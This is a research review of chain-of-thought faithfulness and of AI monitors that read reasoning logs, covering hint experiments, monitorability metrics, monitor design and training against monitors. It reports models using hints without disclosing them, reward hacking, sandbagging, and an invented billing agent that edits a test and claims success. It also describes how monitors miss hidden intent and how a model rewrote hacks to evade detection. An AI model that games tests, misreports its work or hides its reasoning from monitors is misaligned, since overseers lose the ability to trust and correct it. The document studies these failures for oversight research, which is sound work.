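Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether the text reflects the reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to the prompt, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models justified those answers on other grounds. As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the researchers compared similar cases that differed in the biasing feature. The chains of thought never mentioned that feature, so the relevant part of the text was roughly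 constant. If the text alone had led from the question to the answer, the answers should not have followed the bias.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six types of hint in questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Type of hint | What the prompt contains |
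|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Someone's opinion that a certain option is right |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, attributed to the model, that chose the option |
| Visual pattern | A mark next to the right option in the worked examples and next to one option in the real question |
| Metadata | Tags around the question, one of which gives an answer |
| Grader hacking | Code that seems to check for one particular answer |
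| Unethical information | A notice that the model has gained unauthorised access, followed by an answer |

The measure counts only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omission. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to make models exploit hints more often, the models disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

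Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so even the lowest was slightly above the rate Chen and colleagues found for R1. Models disclosed consistency hints least often (35.5%), followed by sycophancy hints (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted disclosure better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of them. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. Final answers are usually much shorter than the chains, though, so some of the gap could come from ordinary condensation.

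These percentages depend on how the chains are classified. In related work on the same 10,276 switched answers, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. The rates also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An average over a mix of hints chosen for convenience is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would disclose some other influence.

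The hint may not have caused some of the switched answers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 198 hardest GPQA questions twice, without any hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second attempt had included a hint towards the right answer, the experiment would have counted those 16 as undisclosed uses of the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) adds that Anthropic's later work corrected for random guessing, but not for guessing between the two or three options that remain after a model has ruled out the others.

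Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging faithfulness by whether the chain mentions a hint. They argue that a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a transformer spreads its computation over a great many numbers and any readable account has to leave things out. To test this, they planted hints in prompts for three small models. Of the answers that switched when the hint was added, at least 80% came with a chain that didn't mention it. Replacing those chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, which shows that the models had used the text even though it left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava report similar findings for larger models and for reasoning models.

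They also drew many chains for the same question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate for one of Google's Gemma models rose to about 90% with 16 chains. They take this as evidence that the earlier chains were only incomplete. But drawing more chains raises the chance of a mention anyway. If a model mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains on every question, at least one of 16 chains would mention it about 89% of the time. Their better argument is that extra chains hardly raised the rate when the hint was metadata or black squares, so drawing more chains doesn't automatically raise it much. That difference may only mean that the models are more inclined to mention a professor's opinion than a metadata tag.

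The difference between an incomplete chain of thought and an unfaithful one matters to someone who wants to know whether the stated reasons were real, but it matters less to a monitor looking for the hint. The hint is missing in both cases, and the monitor normally has only one log to read rather than sixteen.

Reasoning models appear to be more faithful than earlier models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often, but warned that this doesn't make the models highly faithful in absolute terms. The experiments tested for one cue at a time, and many other factors may have affected the answer. Planting cues can show whether a model discloses a cause the experimenter already knows about, but even a perfect score would leave every other cause untested. Editing the reasoning doesn't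 fill this gap, since it shows only that the text affects the answer.

### Hints that the model has to work out

A model can use any of these hints, such as "the answer is A", without reasoning about it, so the argument from necessity gives no reason to expect the hint in the text. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the earlier failures came from tasks on which the model could choose its answer internally and write a rationalisation afterwards. When they made using the hint require several steps of arithmetic, they found no cases in which the model used it without disclosing it.

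METR tested the same idea in August 2025 with harder clues. It assembled 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model was very unlikely to guess. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. A model that then answered correctly with a clue had almost certainly used it. METR wrote 131 clues, some of which took work to interpret. One is a note in a software project that gives the expected answer as the length of a certain Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

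METR also measured how often each model could read a clue correctly without writing anything first. It classed a clue as trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a chain of thought if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. The three types of clue that METR copied from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B).

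METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought. In only three did the model plausibly neither show its main steps nor mention the clue, and METR was not certain that the model had used the clue in those three. This standard was more relaxed than Anthropic's, because a chain could pass by showing the main steps without acknowledging the clue. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, it passes because it has shown the calculation, even though it lied about the source. When METR passed only chains that acknowledged the clue, the models were unreliable even on the hard clues.

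The relaxed standard is often more useful for oversight. A reviewer who sees a model counting the letters of a Latin phrase in the middle of a geometry problem can tell that something is wrong, whatever explanation the model gives. An AI monitor that had not seen the clue detected its use in 99% of runs even when the clue was trivial, with a false positive rate of about 4%. The test was probably easier than real monitoring, because the runs without clues used easier problems and METR had instructed the models to use the clues. Without such instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

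METR does not expect these results to extend to simple influences. A model could take an applicant's sex into account when it reads a CV, or agree with a user to please them, without leaving any trace in the text. The results are more relevant to planning a long deception, which requires complex reasoning, as deciphering a hard clue does.

### When the answer needs the chain but the influence does not

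*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing tasks into those that need a chain of thought and those that don't, as the argument has done so far, is too coarse. A model may need its chain for one part of a task and take in the factor being monitored elsewhere. The paper distinguishes four levels, using the example of a model that diagnoses a patient and a monitor that checks whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis. In the table, a forward pass is one run through the model's layers, which produces one token.

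| Level | What the model needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It may not need a chain at all. | The case is easy and the model can diagnose it immediately. |
| 1 | It needs a chain to reach the answer. | The model has to convert the laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in a single forward pass. |
| 2 | It needs the chain to process the factor itself. | Age tilts many steps of the written reasoning, so the model can't just add its effect at the end. |
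| 3.m | It needs at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the factor. | The model has to reason at length about what the patient's age implies. |

The billing agent from the invented log might be at level 1, because it may need its chain of thought to trace the bug but not to choose the shortcut. Bürger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model needs its chain of thought to discover that a programming task is too hard but not to think of an easy cheat.

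To measure disclosure, they compare how often the model gives a chosen answer with and without the factor in the prompt. Call the first probability p₁₁ and the second p₀₁, with the model writing a chain of thought both times. Then

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

is the smallest share of those answers that the factor must have influenced, or zero if the factor makes the answer less likely. The articulation rate is the share of the same answers in which the chain presents the factor as playing a part. The monitorability score is

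M = min(1, articulation rate / R)

Suppose a model reaches the chosen diagnosis in 60 of 100 runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't, so p₁₁ = 0.60 and p₀₁ = 0.40. Then at least 20 of the 60 diagnoses depended on the patient's sex, which gives R = 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. If the chain of thought uses sex as a reason in only 3 of the 60 diagnoses (5%), when it should do so in at least 20, then M = 0.05/0.33 = 0.15.

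R is a cautious estimate. For example, a model might always rely on a certain blood test when the prompt includes it, and always get the diagnosis right. Without the test, it might still get half the diagnoses right from other evidence. R would then be 0.5, although the test influenced every diagnosis. A score below 1 therefore means the model disclosed the factor less often than even this minimum. The method can't identify which individual chains left out a factor that influenced the answer, because a model's output varies from run to run and a different answer without the factor might be due to chance.

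Bürger and colleagues calculate M only if the factor raises the probability of the answer by more than 8 percentage points. For level 1, the model must also have less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a chain of thought, even with the factor in the prompt. A model that almost never gives the answer without a chain of thought can't have settled on it before writing one, so rationalisation can't explain the omission.

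Their clearest result comes from a set of thyroid cases, in which the model chooses among ten conditions using 22 details about the patient. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, up to 2,000 times on each version of a case. Another model read the chains and checked whether the tested model had used each detail in its reasoning or only repeated it from the prompt. On answers that required a chain, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never mentioned either influence, and M was close to zero for both. The influence of age and sex also went largely undisclosed in a set of synthetic cases with 48 possible diseases.

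They then used a form of truncation to test whether the model had simply added these details at the end. They took a chain that the model had written without the detail, stopped it at 20 points, and forced an answer at each one to find where the most likely answer stopped changing. At that point they added the detail to the prompt but kept the internal states of the existing chain fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore had to work through the chain, even though the model did not write that the patient's sex was a reason, which puts these cases at level 2.

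Editing the chain alone would have given a reassuring result here, since the model relied on its chain. Combining edits with a known cause shows that a factor can affect the answer through a chain the model relies on, even when the chain doesn't mention that factor. Zaman and Srivastava had reached a similar conclusion about hints, which affected the answer partly through chains that didn't mention them.

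This does not contradict METR's findings. Working out a hard clue takes a series of steps about the clue itself, which corresponds to level 3.m. Bürger and colleagues suggest that influences become monitorable at this level if m is large enough, and they think Emmons and colleagues probably tested this level too. Bürger and colleagues have not tested this suggestion themselves, and a model might still write something unrelated during those steps.

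Their evidence has other limits. The tasks are benign. For example, a model that uses a patient's sex to reach a correct diagnosis has done nothing wrong. The models are all openly available, come from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and have at most 31 billion parameters. Any factor with a large enough systematic effect counts as important enough to mention under the score, although it might have changed only close decisions. M also has no penalty for overclaiming, so a model that listed every detail as a reason would score 1. The main lesson for developers is that they have to check whether the *misbehaviour* would require a chain of thought, as well as whether the task does. Nobody has yet measured this for the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour.

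### Passing remarks and direct instructions

Many influences on a model in use are more like the patient's sex than a planted answer key. For example, a user asking for help with a booking mentions an airline's labour disputes, and the model picks another airline. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compared such remarks with open instructions by giving seven reasoning models two versions of each task. In the implicit version, the nudge was a casual detail or pattern in the prompt. In the explicit version, the prompt told the model to follow the nudge and not mention it. An AI monitor based on GPT-5, which was told exactly which nudge to look for, then read the chains of thought. The table shows how often it detected the nudge when the nudge had changed the model's behaviour.

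| Task | Explicit instruction | Implicit influence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62% | 16% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions with a pattern in the position of the answers | 60% | 5% on average for six models, 75% for the seventh |
| Choosing a software library for a program | 94% | 93% |

The models revealed information more often when instructed to hide it, because they tended to discuss the instruction. Many tests of monitoring use such instructions, so they may overestimate how much a monitor would catch without them. The study doesn't fully explain why the coding results are an exception. Models may usually justify their choice of library in detail, in which case a colleague's preference or an ethical concern would come up naturally.

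The multiple-choice task is close to Bürger and colleagues' level 1. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems on which reasoning helps considerably, but a model can favour the third option without reasoning. The match is only approximate because Duzan and Stickland did not check for each question whether the model needed its chain of thought.

They did test nudges that require reasoning. For example, they replaced a statement that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws with a chain of facts about ownership and contracts, scattered through the prompt. On the everyday choices that they could rewrite this way, the share of changed choices that the monitor caught rose from 12% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%, but for Grok 3 Mini only from 31% to 33%. Requiring reasoning helped, as Emmons and colleagues had predicted, but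 the monitor still missed about half of the changed choices. One possible reason is that METR's clues gave the model an answer it couldn't otherwise get, while a nudge is one consideration among many, so a model can work out who owns the airline and then justify its choice by the departure time.

Ordinary instructions from developers also affected detection. The researchers told the models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing, an instruction meant to reduce bias. Detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, but the nudges changed almost as many choices as before.

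Anthropic's interface supplied only summaries of the Claude models' chains of thought, so some of the missing disclosures may have been in the raw traces. This can't explain the whole gap, since the monitor read full traces from the other four models and still missed most of the implicit nudges on the everyday choices. Duzan and Stickland also found that the stronger Claude models could follow longer chains of facts without writing anything. Six links were enough to make most models reason in text, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. If that trend continues, influences that a monitor can now read in the text may no longer appear there as models improve.

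## Experiments with an AI monitor reading the logs

METR used AI monitors mainly to measure what the text disclosed, as did Duzan and Stickland. Other researchers have varied the monitor's setup by hiding part of the log from it, using a stronger or weaker model, or testing it on misbehaviour that nobody had described to it.

### How to build a monitor

Most AI monitors are ordinary language models with a prompt written for monitoring. The developer first decides how much of the log to show the monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three options, which would apply to the invented billing agent as follows.

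| Monitor | What it reads | What it learns about the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only | The request, the agent's actions and their results, and its messages to the user | The agent edited a test, the tests passed, and it claimed success |
| CoT-only | The request and the chain of thought | The agent thought that changing the number would be quicker |
| Full-context | All of this | The agent had that thought and then made the edit |

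The developer then writes the monitor's instruction. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), a paper on models that argue towards a hinted answer, describes a typical one. The monitor, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, received the question with its hint, the chain of thought, the final answer and a short note on how the hints worked. It had to judge whether the model under review would probably have answered differently without the hint, and return a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) asked a broader question. Their monitor read a task's stated aim and the model's reasoning, and decided whether the model was pursuing that aim or another. A narrow question is easier to answer, but it covers only the misbehaviour that the developer thought of.

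The wording of the prompt also affects which errors the monitor makes. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared many models as monitors and found that those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Asking for evidence reduced misses on safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms, apparently because logs in these categories contain plenty of alarming text to quote. The monitors missed many cases of sycophancy and bias whatever the prompt.

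Finally, the developer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every log that scores above it. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 logs in which a coding agent edited a test. In 50 of them the agent tampered with the test, as the billing agent did, and in the other 950 the test really was out of date.

| Threshold | Tampering flagged (of 50) | Honest edits flagged (of 950) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
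|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 40% | 0.2% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 35 | 19 | 70% | 2% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 95 | 90% | 10% | 32% |

A lower threshold raises recall, because the monitor catches more of the tampering, but it also raises the false positive rate and lowers precision. The billing log might score 0.7 if the monitor can read the remark about the quicker route, and 0.4 if it can't. The monitor would need the reasoning to catch the agent at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.3, where it would also flag 95 honest edits.

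A monitor's recall means little without its false positive rate. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flags 2% of harmless logs, then compare how many harmful logs each monitor catches.

### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

In the best-known comparison, OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a separate model search the logs of coding agents for reward hacking. According to a summary by Khursheed and colleagues, reading the chain of thought caught far more hacks than reading the actions alone, but training against the monitor later taught models to hide their intent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that a monitor need not be as good at programming as the agent it reads. This makes sense when the agent states its intention,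 since a reader who could not repair the billing program can still understand "Changing the number in the test is much quicker." The reasoning can also reveal an attempted hack that failed and left nothing suspicious in the finished code.

Khursheed and colleagues tested how this depends on the strength of the monitor. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then used RL to reward it for hacking coding tasks. To get reliable labels, they gave it problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Three Anthropic models of increasing strength (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) read the logs with the reasoning shown or hidden.

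On short programming problems, the monitors caught most hacks, except that Haiku without the reasoning missed more of the hacks by the rule-trained models. The stronger monitors could apparently recognise these hacks from the actions. On tasks from larger software projects, all three monitors caught fewer hacks by the rule-trained models than by the original model after the same RL. Khursheed and colleagues think the rule-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. They caution that these results come from one model and two coding settings.

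Final answers are a poor substitute for the reasoning, as Young's keyword search indicated. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a monitor that read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that a misleading hint had influenced it. For two of the models, it would miss more than 90%. In 11.8% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer, so a monitor that read both would have found no acknowledgment.

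Reading the chain of thought sometimes makes a monitor less accurate. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used RL to train models towards behaviour that rules in the prompt prohibited. The models' chains of thought began to include arguments that the behaviour complied. A small monitor flagged some violations when it saw only the rules and the final answer, but not when it could also read the argument. The number of these reversals grew as training went on. To save money, a company might use a small monitor first and pass only doubtful logs to a stronger one, but a small monitor misled by the argument would not pass the log on. Howe and Carroll add that even strong models are not fully immune to such arguments.

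The same kind of argument could also help a monitor detect a harmful answer. When Khursheed and colleagues used RL to reward harmful answers, 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers came after an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL. A monitor told to look for such arguments would have had one to find before nearly every harmful answer from the rule-trained models. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning would also expose the reversals, but the company would pay for two readings of every log.

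### The tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) introduces a suite of tests for how readable a model's reasoning is in general, which one reward-hacking experiment can't show. OpenAI now runs the suite on new models. In each test, one model does a task and a monitor answers one of three types of question about what the model did.

| Type | What the monitor has to find out | Example |
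|---|---|---|
| Influence | Whether a change made by the experimenter affected the answer | Did the model use the hint? |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Which theorems did it apply to a problem that only a few theorems can solve? |
| Outcome | Whether the output has a certain property | Did the agent hack the tests? |

Researchers can hide the final answer from the monitor so that it has to rely on the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) did this when it ran six of the tests on 12 models.

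The suite reports a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines in its simplest form as

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that flags every log has a recall and a false positive rate of 1, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that flags half the logs at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Influence tests need a more complicated version, because a model may choose the hinted answer for reasons of its own. Guan and colleagues use the same correction that Bürger and colleagues later adopted for their monitorability score. The monitor only has to flag the minimum share R of hinted answers that the hint must have caused:

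g-mean² = min(1, r / R) × √(s₁ × s₀)

Here r is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. The other two terms measure how well the monitor avoids false alarms. The term s₁ is the share of logs it leaves unflagged when the hint is present but the model chooses another answer, and s₀ is the share it leaves unflagged when there is no hint.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it, so R = (60 − 20)/60 = 0.67. The monitor flags 30 of the 60, so r = 0.5 and the first term is 0.75. It correctly leaves unflagged 36 of the 40 runs in which the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer, and 98 of the 100 runs without a hint. The second term is then √(0.90 × 0.98) = 0.94, and the score is 0.70.

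Bürger and colleagues leave the second term out of their score because the labels behind s₁ are unreliable. In one of those 40 runs, the model may have considered the hint at length and then rejected it. A monitor that reports the hint's influence would be right, but the formula would count its report as a false alarm. Like their score, g-mean² describes many runs together and can't show whether the hint caused the answer in any one of them, because that depends on what the model would have done without the hint, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes.

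In September 2026, OpenAI published monitoring results for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the monitor for both. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, as Guan and colleagues had found, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains and more often left them empty or nearly empty.

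This fits the argument from necessity, because Astra can do much more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in OpenAI's report, had both models answer competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought. Sol could solve half of the problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

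In two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In one of these, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that opinion. Bürger and colleagues found much the same with the patient's sex in their thyroid cases.

OpenAI also read some of the logs by hand and found that several differences in score had little to do with how open the models were. On coding tasks, the monitor raised more false alarms about Sol because Sol's honest reasoning mentioned hacks that it had tried and then undone. On a test of whether an agent waits for permission, the monitor and the labelling program differed on which file operation needed permission. Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but on one sabotage test this was because Astra hid its violation less skilfully.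 On two other tests, the improvement did reflect greater openness, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

### Weaker and stronger monitors

A developer may prefer a monitor weaker than the agent, because a model that can't plan a deception is unlikely to be covering for the agent on purpose. A weaker monitor is also cheaper to run on every log. But it may not understand what it reads, or may believe a bad argument, as the small monitors in Howe and Carroll's experiment did. A monitor as strong as the agent could check whether a proper fix to the billing program required a rewrite, but it could have the same faults as the agent, and in the worst case the same unwanted goals.

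A monitor may be too lenient with its own work, even unintentionally. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that monitors judge the same action more favourably when the context implies that they took it themselves. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that stronger models recognise their own answers more often, and that their preference for those answers does the most harm when the answers are worse. Those models were judging answers to questions about long documents, so the effect may be larger or smaller for logs, but the paper warns that a model looking for cheating in its own work may miss some of it. In OpenAI's comparison, Sol read both its own logs and Astra's. Leniency could have lowered Sol's score, though familiarity with its own way of writing could have raised it.

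Using a different model doesn't entirely solve this, because the two models may still be related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) points out that a developer may have built one from the other or trained it on the other's output, or the two may belong to the same family and share a design and much of their training data. Related models are likely to share some blind spots, meaning kinds of bad logs that neither recognises. If both had learned, from the same code, that programmers routinely change the expected value in a test, both might pass the billing agent's edit.

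This limits the benefit of using several monitors. Suppose two monitors each have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, and the company investigates any log that either one flags.

| How the two monitors' errors are related | Combined recall | Combined false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 96% | About 4% |
| They miss the same bad logs but raise different false alarms | 80% | 4% |
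| Identical | 80% | 2% |

In the middle row, the second monitor doubles the false alarms and catches no more bad logs. If the company waits until both monitors flag a log, it gets fewer false alarms, but two monitors with unrelated errors would catch only 64% of the bad logs. Monitors from different companies should share fewer errors, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which measures favouritism between related models in panels of AI judges, cites evidence that judges also prefer unrelated models that behave like them. A developer can check whether two monitors share errors by counting the known bad logs that both miss.

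### The full log or a summary

A long log contains more evidence but is also harder to follow. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether monitors can predict where a sequence of actions is heading. They did worse as the individual steps became less conspicuous, and better when the steps were more clearly parts of one plan. When the monitors missed a danger, they had often focused on single steps instead of the whole sequence, or accepted a procedure because it looked official.

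A summary is quicker to read and could make the overall plan easier to see, but it may omit the motive, as the invented summary of the billing log did. The monitor could open the raw trace whenever a summary looked odd, but one that omits the motive may look normal.

Summaries may also be missing. The UK AI Security Institute planned to use them to monitor Astra during tests of its hacking ability, but OpenAI's interface left out up to 80% of them on long simulated tasks. When summaries are available, their usefulness varies. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which readers tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much a summary or full trace helped depended substantially on how strong the reader was and whether it could see the original prompt.

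### Misbehaviour that nobody has labelled

In these experiments the researchers can calculate recall because they know which logs are bad. A company that monitors real use doesn't know this. Suppose its monitor flags 30 of 1,000 logs and reviewers confirm that 24 are bad. The company knows that the monitor's precision is 80%, but no reviewer has read the other 970 logs. Recall is 80% if 6 of those are bad and 20% if 96 are.

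Reading 100 randomly chosen unflagged logs would help distinguish these cases. Reviewers would expect to find about ten bad logs if 96 were left, but if only 6 were left, they would have slightly more than an even chance of finding none. This assumes they can recognise the bad logs the monitor missed, and some may look harmless to them too.

A monitor with high recall on labelled tests may still miss misbehaviour elsewhere, because the labelled cases are unusual in ways that make them easier to catch. Someone had to think of the misbehaviour to create it, and often told the monitor what to look for. For example, OpenAI tested monitors on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) by instructing Astra and Sol to give wrong answers to some questions about dangerous knowledge. The first stage of its general monitoring system, which read the full logs with that instruction removed,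 caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. A specialised monitor, which looked for sandbagging in the reasoning, caught nearly all of Sol's even when Sol was instructed to avoid detection. Under the same instructions it caught less than 11% of Astra's, so recall measured on Sol would have greatly overestimated recall on Astra, the next model.

Yan and Hewitt studied hacks that models learn in training without any hint or instruction in the prompt. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy of a model with a reward that matched the task and another with a faulty reward. They repeated this with three open models. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the chains of thought from both copies on the same questions.

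| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | Hack rate after training on it | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reply within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Compare two replies that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write a program | Passing some tests but failing others | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. On the first task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning in their chains of thought about how to stay within it. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models mostly reason about what the prompt asks for, and that training changes the output without giving them anything new to reason about. The results also fit the argument from necessity, because a model doesn't need a plan to write too many words.

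The g-mean² scores averaged 0.13, below the 0.25 that a monitor could get on the first two tasks by flagging half the logs at random. This low average reflects how the score is calculated more than how useful the monitor is. A company could use a monitor that catches 18% of hacks and rarely raises a false alarm, but it would have no use for one that flags half the logs at random.

Duzan and Stickland took models that other researchers had trained to hack and tested how often a monitor noticed hidden influences on the models' choice of software library. For a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, the detection rate fell from 75% before this training to 25% after 1,200 steps. For versions of GPT-OSS, it stayed between 88% and 94%. Duzan and Stickland call these results illustrative because the samples were small and the training had rewarded a different kind of misbehaviour.

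### The baseline that the reasoning has to beat

A monitor that catches something may not have needed the chain of thought to do so. The fairest way to check is to run the same monitor on the same logs with the reasoning removed, at the same false positive rate. If it catches 70% of hacks from the actions alone and 75% from the full log, the reasoning has added five percentage points, however often the monitor quotes it. In a simpler comparison of this kind, in Li and colleagues' companion study, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor.

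If the prompt contains a hint and the chain of thought mentions it, a monitor can also succeed by matching the two, without understanding how the model reasoned. Yan and Hewitt avoided this by giving both copies of each model identical prompts, so the monitor had to find any difference in the reasoning itself.

A monitor that knows the right answer can take another shortcut by calling the reasoning faulty because the conclusion is wrong, without finding the error. To distinguish this shortcut from actual error detection, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives the monitor the reference answer in only some trials and checks its verdicts against errors that reviewers had identified independently. A monitor of real work will often have no reference answer, so the score from trials without one is more relevant.

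For some misbehaviour, the best baseline is a simple program that checks the outputs, rather than an AI monitor. Yan and Hewitt's monitor did not see the models' outputs. On the word-limit task, a program that counted the words would have caught every hack, and running all the tests would have exposed the faulty programs. The preference for Gemini is harder to find from the outputs, because a single biased comparison looks like an ordinary opinion. Someone would have to compare many judgments and know which company's model wrote each reply.

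## Training experiments on grading the reasoning

A developer that finds reward hacking in its training logs can look for the flaw that let the hack earn reward and fix it. It can also penalize the reasoning that its monitor flags, so that RL makes such reasoning rarer. In 2022, Lanham proposed both reading the reasoning and training on it, but warned that training on it might make it less reliable for oversight.

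### What a penalty rewards

Suppose the billing agent from the invented log earns one point when the tests pass and loses one point when a monitor flags its reasoning. The rates below are made up.

| What the agent does | Tests pass | Monitor flags it | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the billing code properly | 60% | 2% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
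| Changes the test and writes down why | 100% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Changes the test without writing down why | 100% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The penalty turns open tampering from one of the agent's best choices into its worst, but silent tampering is still a better choice than a proper fix. As training goes on, the developer would see flags fall from 90% of attempts to 5% while the tests kept passing. The developer would see much the same results if the agent had become honest and very good at rewriting billing code.

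A penalty of more than about 13 points would favour the proper fix, but only while the monitor still catches 5% of the silent tampering, and training lowers that rate too. The result also depends on what the agent tries, because RL can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. An agent that always states its motive might learn to fix the program before it ever tampers silently. A safer remedy is to correct the scoring. If no test in this task should change, the grader can compare the test file before and after the agent's work and give no points if it was altered. Tampering then earns no points, so the agent gains nothing by leaving out its motive.

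In Baker and colleagues' study, coding agents trained against the monitor learned to hide their intent, which is the outcome in the last row of the table. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the study in a January 2026 issue brief as evidence that readable reasoning is easily lost. It recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

Anthropic has tested how well a monitor withstands repeated attempts to evade it, without training a model to evade it. For an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took logs of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough for Anthropic to treat it as severe. With up to 50 attempts and feedback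 from the monitor, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against its monitors. The condition would be more realistic for a company that did, since RL gives a model feedback on far more than 50 attempts.

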